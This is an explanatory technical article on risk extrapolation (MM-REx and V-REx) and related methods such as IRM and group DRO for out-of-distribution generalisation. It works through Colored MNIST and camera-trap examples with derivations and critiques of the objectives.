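# Risk extrapolation: penalising differences in loss between training environments

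## Training environments, risks and spurious features

Risk extrapolation (REx) is a method for training machine-learning models that will have to work on data unlike their training data. It applies when the training data come from several sources, such as different countries or years, and it pushes a model's average loss to be equal across those sources. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues proposed the method in a March 2020 preprint, *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*. One form of REx minimises the largest of a family of weighted sums of the losses, in which some weights may be negative, and the other adds a penalty on the variance of the losses.

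The usual illustration of the problem is a cow on a beach. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran photographs of cows through a commercial image tagger. It labelled a cow in a pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, but its top five labels for a cow on a beach included water, beach and seashore, and no animal.

In their main experiment, Beery and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures from camera traps (fixed cameras that a passing animal sets off) at ten locations in the American Southwest, then tested it both there and at nine new locations. Error rose from 19% at the familiar locations to 41% at the new ones, even though the region and the species were the same. Cropping each picture to a box around the animal removed most of the background and lowered the two error rates to 8% and 20%, but the rate was still more than twice as high at the new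 locations. The background is probably a large part of the problem but not all of it, since lighting and camera type also differ between locations and affect how the animal inside the box looks.

A model can learn to rely on a spurious feature even when training works as intended. In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues imagine a set of pictures in which most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts. A rule that separates green landscapes from beige ones classifies most of these pictures correctly. The rule is also easy to learn, and minimising average error does not favour a rule based on horns and humps over one based on grass. Testing the model on held-out pictures from the same collection would not expose the fault, because those pictures have the same bias.

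A record of where each picture came from can expose a spurious feature. Suppose that 80% of the cow pictures from one country show a pasture, and 90% of those from another. Grass is strongly linked to cows in both countries, but the strength of the link varies, while cows look the same in both. Researchers often discard this information. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of MNIST, the best-known collection of handwritten digits. The original digits came from different writers under different conditions, and the compilers shuffled them so that the training and test sets would hold similar mixes of writers. Shuffling makes the test easier to pass, but it also removes the evidence about which patterns are stable from one writer to the next.

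### Terms

An environment is one source of data with its own probability distribution over inputs X and labels Y; many papers call it a "domain". In the running example, X is a picture, Y is "cow" or "camel", and each country is an environment. The risk of a model f in environment e is its expected loss there, R_e(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], where the loss ℓ measures how bad a single prediction is. If ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate. The goal is to keep the largest risk low across all environments where the model may be used, including those that supplied no training data.

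Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), pools the pictures from all countries and minimises the average loss over the pool, and the grass rule does well by that standard.

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the largest risk among the training environments instead. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) derives it as protection against every mixture of the training groups. A mixture's risk is a weighted average of the groups' risks, so it can't exceed the risk of the worst group, and minimising that one is enough. The paper's groups are finer than countries. In its Waterbirds data, which combine photographs of birds with backgrounds of land or water, a group is a pair of bird type and background, and the smallest group (waterbirds on land) has 56 of the 4,795 training pictures. Sorting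 pictures this way requires already knowing which feature misleads. If the groups are countries, most cows stand on grass even in the hardest country, and lowering its risk may leave the grass rule in place. Arjovsky and colleagues show formally that, under regularity conditions, a solution to this kind of worst-case training is also a stationary point of some average of the training risks with non-negative weights, so the method amounts to ERM on a reweighted pool.

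A spurious feature is one whose relation to the label changes between environments, like the background in this example. An invariant predictor relies only on features whose relation to the label is the same in every environment, which here means the animal's shape. A model that always gives the same answer is also invariant but useless, so every method in this family must require low risk as well as invariance.

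Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the proposal of Arjovsky and colleagues, splits the model into a representation Φ, which turns a picture into features, and a classifier w on top of it. IRM requires that one and the same w be optimal in every environment. If grass were among the features, the best classifier for the second country would lean on it more heavily than the best one for the first, so Φ has to discard grass. Solving this exactly means nesting one optimisation inside another. The practical version, IRMv1, fixes w at the number 1 and adds a penalty to the summed risks:

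Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_w R_e(w·Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1.

A gradient of zero in an environment means no small rescaling of the model's outputs would lower the risk there. λ sets the penalty's weight.

Two more terms describe how environments differ. Covariate shift is a change in P(X), the distribution of the inputs, while P(Y|X) stays fixed. For example, the second country may have more pictures taken at dusk, but a given picture is just as likely to show a cow in either country. Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X). Whether the cow pictures involve concept shift depends on how clearly they show the animal. If every picture shows it clearly, the whole picture determines the label in both countries, so P(Y|X) is the same and only the relation between the label and the background alone has changed. If the animal is blurred, the background becomes evidence about the label, and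 the strength of that evidence differs between countries, so P(Y|X) changes.

### Colored MNIST

The test problem that runs through this literature has that blur built in, in the form of wrong labels. Arjovsky and colleagues made Colored MNIST from the grey digits of MNIST. Each example starts with a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0–4 and 1 for the digits 5–9. A random flip with probability 0.25 turns this into the final label, the one that counts in both training and testing. Last comes the colour, red or green, which matches the final label except with a probability that depends on the environment: 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment. Colour therefore agrees with the label 80%, 90% and 10% of the time. (Krueger and colleagues write that the colour is "80% or 90% correlated" with the label, but these are rates of agreement; with balanced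 classes the correlation coefficients are 0.6 and 0.8, and −0.8 at test.)

The order of the steps matters. Because the colour follows the final label and not the digit, it carries information about the label that the shape of the digit does not. The error rates of two simple rules follow directly:

| Rule | First training environment | Second training environment | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
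| Colour only | 20% | 10% | 90% |
| Shape only | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The shape rule is wrong only where labels were flipped, so no model that ignores colour can have an error rate below 25%. The colour rule has a lower error rate in both training environments. It is also better by the standard of group DRO, since its worst training error is 20%, against 25% for the shape rule. The only sign in the training data that the colour rule is unreliable is that its error rate differs between the two environments.

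A real model can use both features at once. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) analysed this case in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* by replacing the picture with two bits, one for shape and one for colour. In a pool with equal shares of the two training environments, colour is wrong 15% of the time and shape 25%, and their errors are independent given the label. Shape is right and colour wrong with probability 0.75 × 0.15 = 0.1125, and the reverse has probability 0.25 × 0.85 = 0.2125. When the two bits disagree, the label matches colour about 65% of the time, so the predictor that minimises the pooled loss follows colour. When they agree, it follows both with more confidence. Its yes-or-no answers are therefore the same as those of the colour rule, and 90% of them are wrong at test.

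With labels coded as −1 and +1 and half the squared error as the loss, Kamath and colleagues put the pooled predictor's risk in the test environment at 0.985, against 0.5 for a model that always outputs zero and 0.375 for the best predictor that uses shape alone. By the same calculation, the pooled predictor's risk is about 0.27 and 0.17 in the two training environments, well below the shape predictor's risk, which is the same in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues found that neural networks trained with ERM on the actual images also do worse than chance in the test environment.

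The harm a spurious feature does depends on how strong it is relative to the stable feature. In Colored MNIST, the designers made colour, the spurious feature, stronger than shape. Kamath and colleagues also tried a milder case in which shape is wrong 10% of the time and colour 20% or 25%. In this case, the pooled predictor gives the same yes-or-no answers as the shape rule, and colour affects only its confidence. Reversing colour at test does moderate harm, raising the pooled predictor's risk from about 0.15 to 0.28, while the invariant predictor's risk stays at 0.18.

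### Interventions and the premise of risk extrapolation

Most researchers in the field use structural causal models (SCMs) to explain why the relation between shape and label should survive in a new environment when the one between colour and label does not. An SCM gives each variable an equation that computes it from its direct causes and its own noise term. An intervention replaces one or more of these equations and leaves the rest unchanged. In Colored MNIST, the digit is a cause of the label, the label is a cause of the colour, and the environments differ by an intervention on the equation for colour. The distribution of the label given all its direct causes stays the same under interventions on any variables other than the label. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) built a method on this fact in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*. The method searches for sets of variables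 whose relation to the label is stable across environments, and it works without information about which variables the interventions changed. It does require the label's direct causes to be among the measured variables, which makes it hard to apply when the measurements are pixels.

Arjovsky and colleagues give a small example in which a cause X₁ is random with variance σ², the target Y equals X₁ plus noise of variance σ², and an effect X₂ equals Y plus noise of variance 1. The two training environments set σ² to 10 and 20. A least-squares fit on both inputs gives X₂ a weight of 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second, while a fit on X₁ alone gives X₁ a weight of 1 in both. Fixing X₂ at a million in a new environment would make the predictions of a model fitted on both inputs absurdly large, without changing those of a model fitted on X₁ alone.

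An invariant predictor can have different risks in different environments, which Krueger and colleagues acknowledge when discussing their own method. In this example, the invariant rule predicts Y by X₁ and has an expected squared error of σ², so its risk is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. In Colored MNIST, the invariant predictor has equal risks because 25% of the labels are flipped in every environment.

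Risk extrapolation (REx) needs only one number from each training environment, the risk, whereas Peters and colleagues compare whole distributions of prediction errors and IRM compares optimal classifiers. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)*, published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2021, Krueger, Caballero and colleagues assume that the variation between training environments is representative of what a model will meet at test time, but that the shifts at test time may be more extreme. Colored MNIST satisfies this assumption by design, because the agreement between colour and label shifts by ten percentage points between training environments and then shifts much further at test time.

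Whether the premise holds depends on the choice of training environments. If colour had agreed with the label 80% of the time in both, the colour rule would have had an error of 20% in each, and comparing the risks would not have shown that the rule was unreliable. The comparison also cannot reveal a model's reliance on a property that never varied in training, such as the thickness of the pen strokes, but changes at test.

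## Affine combinations of risks and the minimax objective

Minimax risk extrapolation (MM-REx) builds the comparison of training risks into the training objective. It starts from group DRO, which protects against every mixture of the training environments, and lets some of the weights in the mixture be negative. For m training environments, Krueger and colleagues define the objective as

R_MM(f) = max Σ_e λ_e R_e(f), over all weights with Σ_e λ_e = 1 and λ_e ≥ λ_min for every e.

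A weighted sum whose weights add to 1 is an affine combination. If none of the weights is negative, it is also a convex combination, which is another name for a mixture. The user fixes λ_min, the lowest weight an environment can receive, before training. (The 2020 preprint writes the bound as −β, so a larger β there means a more negative λ_min.)

The maximum has a closed form, so training does not require a search over weights. First give every environment the lowest weight, λ_min. These weights add up to mλ_min, and since the total must be 1, an amount 1 − mλ_min is left to hand out. Each unit of it adds the risk of whichever environment receives it, so the sum is largest when all of it goes to the environment with the highest risk. That environment ends up with a weight of λ_min + (1 − mλ_min) = 1 − (m − 1)λ_min, and each of the others keeps λ_min. Hence

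R_MM(f) = (1 − mλ_min) · max_e R_e(f) + λ_min · Σ_e R_e(f).

Suppose a model has risks of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7 in three environments, and λ_min = −1. The worst environment gets a weight of 3 and the others get −1 each, so the objective is 2.1 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 1.6. The closed form also gives 4 × 0.7 − 1.2 = 1.6.

If R̄ is the mean of the training risks, the formula becomes R̄ + (1 − mλ_min)(max_e R_e − R̄), the mean risk plus a penalty on the gap between the largest risk and the mean. At λ_min = 1/m the penalty vanishes, which leaves ERM if the environments are of equal size. At λ_min = 0 the objective is the largest risk, as in group DRO, and below 0 the gap has a weight greater than 1. With two environments, the penalty is (½ − λ_min) times the absolute difference between the risks. With more than two, the objective depends only on the largest risk and the sum of the others, so risks of 0.25, 0.25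 and 0.7 also give 1.6. The variance penalty in the other form of REx does distinguish these two cases.

If a model's risks are all equal, the objective equals that common risk, whatever λ_min is. For any other model, the objective grows without limit as λ_min tends to −∞. In this limit, minimising the objective means choosing the predictor with the lowest risk among those whose risks are equal in all environments, which is the REx principle.

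### Where MM-REx parts from group DRO

Suppose there are two environments and two models. The first model has risks of 0.1 and 0.4, and the second has a risk of 0.45 in both environments. Group DRO selects the first model because its largest risk is lower. Under MM-REx, the first model's objective is 0.4(1 − λ_min) + 0.1λ_min = 0.4 − 0.3λ_min, while the second's is 0.45 for every λ_min. MM-REx therefore selects the second model when λ_min is below −1/6.

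The second model is worse in both training environments. Neither ERM nor group DRO would select it over the first, because their weights are non-negative and a model that is better everywhere therefore has the lower objective. Under MM-REx with a negative λ_min, lowering the risk in an environment other than the worst raises the objective. This lets the method reject a feature that helps in every training environment but helps unevenly, and it is also the method's main danger. If the risks above are error rates, a coin toss, which has an error rate of 0.5 everywhere, has a lower objective than the first model once λ_min is below −1/3.

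Arjovsky and colleagues showed that worst-case training amounts to ERM on a reweighted pool. Negative weights also put MM-REx outside this result, because reweighting a pool cannot give an example a negative weight. In Krueger and colleagues' Colored MNIST experiments, networks trained with MM-REx classified 66% of the test images correctly, compared with 22% for training on the worst environment's risk and 17% for ERM. Krueger and colleagues took their training settings from earlier work that had tuned them on the test environment, and they present the result only as a demonstration that the method can work when properly tuned.

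MM-REx inherits a weakness from group DRO. *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* (2025) describes a setting in which one training environment has noisier labels than all the others. In that setting, minimising the largest mean squared error means learning the regression function of the noisiest environment (the average label for each input) and ignoring the rest. A negative λ_min can make the fit worse. Suppose a model can only output a constant, and the labels have mean 0 and noise variance 4 in one environment, and mean 1 and noise variance 1 in the other. With group DRO, the model outputs 0 and has risks of 4 and 2. With MM-REx and λ_min = −1, it outputs −1, which is further from both means and has a risk of 5 in each environment.

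The objective is also harder to optimise. Its gradient pushes the highest risk down and the others up, so the push on an environment's risk reverses when that risk becomes the highest. Krueger and colleagues found that training typically entered a phase in which the risks were so close that the highest one changed rapidly between iterations, while the average risk declined slowly.

The objective is also not always convex, even when every risk is. *Constructive and consistent estimation of quadratic minimax* (2024) notes that the maximum of several weighted sums of squared-error risks can be non-convex, and so have more than one minimiser, unless all the weights are non-negative. The paper treats sums whose weights share a sign, but mixed signs can also make the maximum non-convex. For example, if a model has one parameter b and its two risks are 1 + b² and 3b², both risks and the group DRO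 objective are lowest at b = 0. The MM-REx objective with λ_min = −1 has a local maximum there and two minima near b = ±0.71, where both risks are 1.5.

### Reaching the Colored MNIST test environment

An affine combination of risks can be the risk in another environment. Risk is an expected loss, so it is linear in the distribution, and Σ_e λ_e R_e(f) is the risk of f under the combined distribution Σ_e λ_e P_e. For instance, if two environments differ only in how often a colour matches the label, a combination with a negative weight can describe an environment in which the colour matches less often than in either.

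Colored MNIST fits this description exactly. The following arithmetic uses the error rates of the colour rule and the shape rule, and does not come from a paper. The environments differ only in how often the colour disagrees with the label. Since the weights must add to 1, only one pair turns the two training rates, 0.2 and 0.1, into the test rate:

8 × 0.2 − 7 × 0.1 = 0.9.

The test distribution is 8 times the first training distribution minus 7 times the second, so every model's test risk is 8R₁ − 7R₂. For the shape rule, this correctly gives 8 × 0.25 − 7 × 0.25 = 0.25. The formula also holds for losses that depend on a model's confidence. In the two-bit version of Kamath and colleagues, the predictor that minimises the pooled squared error has training risks of 0.2691 and 0.1668. The formula gives 8 × 0.2691 − 7 × 0.1668 = 0.985, which matches the test risk they reported.

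The risks of real networks fall close to this line. Krueger and colleagues trained networks on Colored MNIST and evaluated them in environments with many rates of agreement between colour and label. Extrapolating linearly from the two training risks accurately predicted the risks in the other environments.

MM-REx considers the weights 8 and −7 only if λ_min is −7 or lower. Yet the shape rule already has the better objective at much milder settings:

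| λ_min | Weights on the first and second training environments | Objective for the colour rule | Objective for the shape rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (group DRO) | 1 and 0 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| −0.5 | 1.5 and −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| −3 | 4 and −3 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| −7 | 8 and −7 | 0.90 | 0.25 |

The colour rule's objective is 0.2 − 0.1λ_min, which exceeds 0.25 when λ_min falls below −0.5. The two thresholds differ because they require the set of combinations to reach different environments. The shape rule has the lower objective once the set includes an environment where colour is wrong more than 25% of the time, which is how often shape is wrong. The objective is an upper bound on every model's test risk only if the set includes the test environment, where colour is wrong 90% of the time.

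If a model can combine both features, the best predictor under squared error keeps using colour to adjust its confidence until λ_min is lowered to −3. In the hardest combination at that setting, colour matches the label half the time and so carries no information about it. No predictor can therefore have a lower risk there than the best one based on shape alone. That predictor has the same risk in every other combination, so it minimises the maximum risk at −3 and at every lower setting. The test environment still lies far outside the set of combinations at λ_min = −3, but the predictor does as well there as in training because its risk does not depend on colour.

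### Quasi-distributions

A set wide enough to contain the test environment also contains combinations that describe no possible environment. At λ_min = −7, the weights may be reversed, with −7 on the first training environment and 8 on the second, and the colour would then disagree with the label −60% of the time. The probabilities in an affine combination of distributions always sum to 1, but negative weights can make some of them negative, in which case the combination is a quasi-distribution. A rule that always answers against the colour has error rates of 80% and 90% in the two training environments, so its objective at this setting is 8 × 0.9 − 7 × 0.8 = 1.6, an error rate of 160%.

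How soon this happens depends on how different the training environments are. With weights of 2 and −1, any outcome more than twice as likely in the second environment as in the first gets a negative probability. With weights of 8 and −7, the outcome only has to be more than 8/7 times as likely, or about 14% more. Colored MNIST falls just below this threshold, because examples with matching colours are 12.5% more common in the second training environment than in the first.

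Krueger and colleagues interpret a negative probability as a positive one with the sign of the loss reversed, so the objective rewards errors on examples with negative probability. They note that even if the loss has no upper limit, a model cannot lower the objective forever by making huge errors on these examples, because equal weights of 1/m are always permitted and the maximum can therefore never be lower than the mean training risk. In their view, negative probabilities discourage confident or extreme predictions based on features that vary between environments, since such predictions would make the risks unequal.

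Another of their examples has four environments and two binary variables, X₁ and X₂. The pairs of probabilities (P(X₁ = 1), P(X₂ = 1)) are (0.4, 0.1), (0.4, 0.9), (0.6, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.9), and λ_min is −1/2. If the last environment is the worst, it gets a weight of 1 + 3 × ½ = 2.5, and the others get −0.5 each. In the combination,

P(X₁ = 1) = 2.5 × 0.6 − 0.5 × (0.4 + 0.4 + 0.6) = 0.8,

P(X₂ = 1) = 2.5 × 0.9 − 0.5 × (0.1 + 0.9 + 0.1) = 1.7.

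The first number is a valid probability and describes a plausible stronger shift in X₁, but the second is impossible. By symmetry, the other three corners have P(X₁ = 1) at 0.2 or 0.8 and P(X₂ = 1) at −0.7 or 1.7, so none of the four corners is a valid probability distribution.

MM-REx enlarges the set of all mixtures of the training environments about its centre by the same factor in every direction. The factor is 1 − mλ_min, which is 3 here. X₁ varied little in training and has room to vary three times as much, but X₂ had already covered most of its possible range. Keeping P(X₂ = 1) at or below 1 would require λ_min to be no lower than −1/16, and P(X₁ = 1) could then range only from 0.375 to 0.625, hardly more than in training. A user who wants protection against a much larger shift in X₁ therefore has to accept a penalty based partly on impossible values of P(X₂ = 1).

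### What the objective guarantees

For any model f and any permitted weights, Σ_e λ_e R_e(f) is at most R_MM(f), because R_MM(f) is the maximum of such sums. So if the test distribution is an affine combination of the training distributions with no weight below λ_min, the model's test risk is at most R_MM(f). This bound holds without any assumptions about causes and effects. It also holds when the permitted combinations include quasi-distributions, though these can make it much higher than the risk in any real environment.

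Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021), in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*, question whether this is a useful notion of extrapolation. They model the problem as a game in which a learner picks a model and an adversary then picks weights, and show that the adversary's best choice is always one of m fixed combinations, each with the extra weight on a different environment. Group DRO reduces in the same way to the m training environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that the objective's meaning is unclear, since extrapolation should be fundamentally harder than interpolation. The reduction alone seems a weak objection, because a fixed combination can be a new environment, as it is in Colored MNIST at λ_min = −7. They also note that the combination need not be a probability distribution. This is more serious, because when it isn't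 one, the bound covers a case that can never arise, and the model may give up accuracy to guard against it.

The bound concerns true risks, which training can only estimate from samples, and large weights magnify the errors in the estimates. With weights of 8 and −7, an error of half a percentage point in each training risk can shift the combination by 7.5 points. Large neural networks can also fit their training data almost perfectly, which brings all the measured losses, and therefore the objective, close to zero whatever λ_min is. Sagawa and colleagues saw this with group DRO when they trained networks to recognise hair colour in CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities' faces. With standard settings, ERM and group DRO both fitted every training group almost perfectly, and both were right on only 41% of the test pictures in the worst group. A much stronger penalty on the size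 of the network's weights prevented the perfect fit and raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy to 87%.

The bound also does not cover shifts outside the affine span of the training environments, which is the set of distributions that some choice of weights can produce. Because the weights add to 1, any probability that is the same in all the training environments is the same throughout the span. In Colored MNIST, 25% of the labels are flipped in both training environments, so every combination has that same rate. If the rate rose to 40% at test, the shape rule would be wrong 40% of the time, even though its objective is 0.25 at every value of λ_min.

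The restriction is severe for photographs. The new camera-trap locations in Beery and colleagues' study had backgrounds that appeared in none of the training pictures. A picture that has zero probability in every training environment also has zero probability in every affine combination of them, so no value of λ_min brings the new locations into the set. A model's risk at a new location may still be lower than the objective, but predicting that requires a further assumption about how locations differ.

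## The variance penalty and how it acts during training

Variance risk extrapolation (V-REx) drops the search for a worst case and penalises differences between the training risks directly. For m environments its objective is

R_V(f) = R̄ + β · Var(R_1, …, R_m), with Var = (1/m) Σ_e (R_e − R̄)²,

where R̄ is again the mean of the training risks. At β = 0 only the mean is left, and a larger β puts more weight on equality. Krueger and colleagues use the sum of the risks where this formula has their mean, so their β is m times as large for the same objective. The right size of β also depends on the scale of the loss. Doubling the loss doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so β has to be halved to leave the choice of model unchanged.

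Expanding the squares shows that the variance is half the mean squared difference between two risks:

Var = (1/2m²) Σ_i Σ_j (R_i − R_j)².

The average runs over all m² ordered pairs, including each environment paired with itself. With two environments, the variance penalty is (R_1 − R_2)²/4. The MM-REx penalty for the same two risks is (½ − λ_min)|R_1 − R_2|, so with two environments the methods differ only in whether they square the difference or take its absolute value.

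With three or more environments, models with the same MM-REx objective can also have different variances. The two earlier sets of risks with the same objective (0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, and 0.25, 0.25 and 0.7) have variances of 0.0467 and 0.0450. Krueger and colleagues also show that MM-REx is not the same as penalising the absolute differences between all pairs of risks. In that penalty, the weight on each risk depends on its rank, and with three environments the middle risk has a weight of zero.

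Like MM-REx, V-REx forces the risks to be equal in the limit. If the largest difference between two training risks is ε, at least one risk lies ε/2 or more from the mean, so the variance of the m risks is at least ε²/(4m). The V-REx objective therefore grows without bound as β does, unless ε is zero.

Because V-REx penalises the square of the gap between risks, it can leave a gap at finite penalty strengths where MM-REx would leave none. Suppose that allowing a small gap d between two risks lowers their mean by cd. Under V-REx the net change in the objective is −cd + βd²/4, which is lowest at d = 2c/β, and this gap shrinks as β grows but never reaches zero. Under MM-REx the net change is (½ − λ_min − c)d, so the best gap is exactly zero once λ_min is below ½ − c.

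### The weight on each environment

A step of gradient descent on V-REx follows a weighted sum of the environments' gradients. Raising R_e by a small amount δ raises the mean by δ/m and the variance by 2(R_e − R̄)δ/m. (The shift of R̄ inside the other deviations has no effect, since the deviations sum to zero.) The weight on environment e is therefore

(1/m)(1 + 2β(R_e − R̄)).

These weights always add to 1, so each step lowers an affine combination of the risks, as in MM-REx, but with coefficients that change as the risks change. An environment's weight turns negative when its risk is more than 1/(2β) below the mean, and its term then pushes its loss up. Because the weights add to 1, a change to the model that lowers every risk by the same amount counts for as much as under ERM, and only uneven reductions can count for less.

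In Colored MNIST, the colour rule's error rates of 0.2 and 0.1 have a mean of 0.15 and a variance of 0.0025. The shape rule has a constant error rate of 0.25, so it has the better objective when 0.15 + 0.0025β exceeds 0.25, or when β is above 40. At β = 40, the colour rule's weights are 2.5 on the first environment and −1.5 on the second. The second weight is negative whenever β is above 10, so for β between 10 and 40 the gradient pushes up the loss in the easier environment even though the colour rule still has the better objective.

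A model that can mix the two features gives up colour gradually. In the two-bit version of Colored MNIST from Kamath and colleagues, the best predictor is a weighted sum of the shape bit and the colour bit. Minimising V-REx directly, with half the squared error as the loss, gives the following values, which are a calculation for illustration and not a published result:

| β | Weight on shape | Weight on colour | Training risks | Test risk |
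|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.269 and 0.167 | 0.985 |
| 40 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.271 and 0.213 | 0.681 |
| 100 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.292 and 0.254 | 0.558 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.357 and 0.350 | 0.402 |
| limit | 0.50 | 0 | 0.375 and 0.375 | 0.375 |

MM-REx reaches the last row exactly at λ_min = −3. V-REx only approaches it, and the colour weight falls roughly in proportion to 1/β once β is large. This may partly explain why experimenters use such large penalties. In a random search over settings for variants of Colored MNIST, Krueger and colleagues drew the penalty weight from between 100 and 1,000,000.

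Their networks follow the same pattern. After 500 epochs (passes through the training data), the plotted line of risks across Colored MNIST environments is flatter at larger values of β. Of the values shown, β = 100 (in their scaling) gives the lowest worst-case risk on the two training environments, so that network is the best by group DRO's criterion. Larger values raise the training risks further but make performance more consistent across the other environments.

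Krueger and colleagues recommend V-REx over MM-REx for practical use because they found it simpler, more stable and more effective. With settings tuned on the Colored MNIST test environment, V-REx classified 68.7% of the test images correctly, while a network trained on grey images reached 73.0%. V-REx's lead of 2.6 points over MM-REx is not large compared with the reported uncertainties of 0.9 and 1.5 points.

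The argument from stability is stronger. When the order of two risks changes, the MM-REx weights jump, whereas the V-REx weights change smoothly and both equal ½ when the risks are equal. Krueger and colleagues plot both gradient fields and suggest that this smoothness explains V-REx's better results.

### Penalising the standard deviation

Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Variance Penalization*, complain that V-REx has no derivation from risk extrapolation, despite its name, and no theory to support its usefulness. They make a small change to the penalty and replace the variance with its square root, the standard deviation s:

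R̄ + λs.

This objective is the worst case over a set of affine combinations. Let the weights q_e add to 1. Since their deviations from 1/m sum to zero, the combined risk is

Σ_e q_e R_e = R̄ + Σ_e (q_e − 1/m)(R_e − R̄).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the last sum is at most the distance of the weights from equal weights, √(Σ_e (q_e − 1/m)²), multiplied by √m · s. If that distance may not exceed λ/√m, the largest possible value is therefore R̄ + λs. The weights that reach it are

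q_e = (1/m)(1 + λ(R_e − R̄)/s).

MM-REx sets a lower bound on each weight separately, while Xie and colleagues confine all the weights to a ball around 1/m.

A similar derivation also works for V-REx, which answers part of their complaint. In place of a fixed limit on the distance, subtract a charge for it:

R_V(f) = max { Σ_e q_e R_e − (m/4β) Σ_e (q_e − 1/m)² }, over all weights that add to 1.

For the colour rule at β = 40, the maximising weights are 2.5 and −1.5. Subtracting the charge of 0.10 from the combined risk of 0.35 gives the 0.25 found above. A model's risk under any affine combination of the training distributions is therefore at most its V-REx objective plus the charge for that combination. The Colored MNIST test environment has weights of 8 and −7, for which the charge is 1.41 at β = 40 and 0.056 at β = 1,000. So β must be large for the V-REx objective to give a useful bound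 on the risk under a shift of that size.

Xie and colleagues describe their method as equivalent to MM-REx. With two environments, the two methods are exactly equivalent when λ = 1 − 2λ_min. With more environments, they prove that some λ makes the two objectives equal for a given model and data set, but this λ can differ between models. For example, at λ_min = −1, the MM-REx penalty is 1.2 both for risks of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7 and for risks of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.7. To match it, λ must be 5.56 in the first case and 5.66 in the second. Over all possible sets of three risks, the necessary λ at this λ_min ranges from 2.83 to 5.66.

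A further theorem in the paper holds uniformly over data sets, for weights that satisfy both the ball constraint and the lower bound, but its guarantee is weak when there are few environments. It holds with probability at least 1 − exp(−nε²σ²/8M²), minus a second term, where n is the number of environments, M the maximum loss, σ² the variance of the risk across environments and ε a number below 1. Since σ² cannot exceed M²/4, the guaranteed probability is below 9% with three environments, and reaching 90% would require at least 74.

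The main practical advantage of using the standard deviation is that it gives a rule for choosing λ. Xie and colleagues assume that the training environments are random draws from a population of environments. For a fixed model and many draws, the mean risk over the population is then below R̄ + λs with a probability of about Φ(√n · λ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Setting λ = 1.96/√n makes this probability 97.5%, which gives λ = 1.132 for three training environments.

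Three is a small number of environments for a large-sample argument. If the risks were normally distributed, the exact probability would be about 87%. The rule also protects the average over a population rather than the worst environment, so λ shrinks towards zero as the number of environments grows. With three environments and λ = 1.132, no weight in the worst combination can fall below about −0.2, which allows very little extrapolation.

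On Colored MNIST the rule gives too small a penalty. With two environments it would set λ to 1.39, but the shape-based predictor has the better objective only when λ is above 2. In the two-bit version, a predictor trained at λ = 1.39 still gives colour more weight than shape (0.46 against 0.37). The colour weight reaches zero at λ = 7, which corresponds to λ_min = −3.

Xie and colleagues tested the standard-deviation penalty on PACS, a benchmark of photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. They trained on three of these domains at a time and measured accuracy in the worst of all four. Averaged over the four possible left-out domains, the standard-deviation penalty scored 87.0%, V-REx with a penalty weight of 1 scored 86.9%, group DRO 86.7% and ERM 86.2%. For a given left-out domain, repeated runs of ERM and of the standard-deviation penalty varied by up to 2.4 points, and every score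 was the best reached at any time during training. On VLCS, which combines four collections of photographs, the standard-deviation penalty did not consistently improve on ERM. These results give little reason to choose one penalty over another.

In another experiment, Xie and colleagues trained networks on Colored MNIST with an objective that did not favour low risk but drove every training risk to the same preset value, first 0.5 and later 5,000. These networks were about as accurate as networks trained with half the labels flipped, which made shape uninformative. One saved network predicted the label that the colour indicated, and another predicted the opposite label. Equalising the risks did not make these networks use shape, so V-REx must rely partly on its mean-risk term to do so.

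*Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model* (Lai and Wang, 2024) also uses the idea of a population of environments. Total variation measures how much a function changes over its domain, and engineers penalise it to remove noise from signals and images. Lai and Wang interpret the gradient penalty of IRMv1 as a squared form of total variation. They also generalise V-REx from a finite list of equally weighted environments to any probability measure over environments. The objective becomes E_e[R_e] + λE_e[(R_e − E_e[R_e])²], and they call the result a variant of the same model.

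The generalisation is useful when some environments should count for more, or when the environment is a continuous quantity such as temperature. The link to total variation is looser because variance ignores which environments are neighbours. Shuffling the risks among equally weighted temperatures would leave the variance unchanged but would usually change the total variation. The objective also places no constraint on an environment to which the measure gives zero probability, which counts against Lai and Wang's claim that the result explains why V-REx can extrapolate to a larger region. If the test environment is instead drawn from the same measure, Cantelli's inequality guarantees that the probability of a risk at least three standard deviations above the mean is at most 10%.

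### Variance between environments and variance between examples

Older methods penalise the variance of the losses on single examples rather than the variance between environments, as in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization* (Maurer and Pontil, 2009) and *Variance-based Regularization with Convex Objectives* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2019). These methods are meant to perform well on new data from the same distribution, and they don't need a record of which environment each example came from.

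Penalising the variance in loss between examples can favour the opposite model from penalising the variance between environments. In the pooled Colored MNIST data, the colour rule is wrong on 15% of the examples, so its loss has a variance of 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275 across examples. The shape rule is wrong on 25%, which gives 0.1875. A penalty on the variance between examples would therefore strengthen the preference for colour. V-REx penalises only the part of the variance that comes from the difference between the environments, which is 0.0025 of the colour rule's 0.1275.

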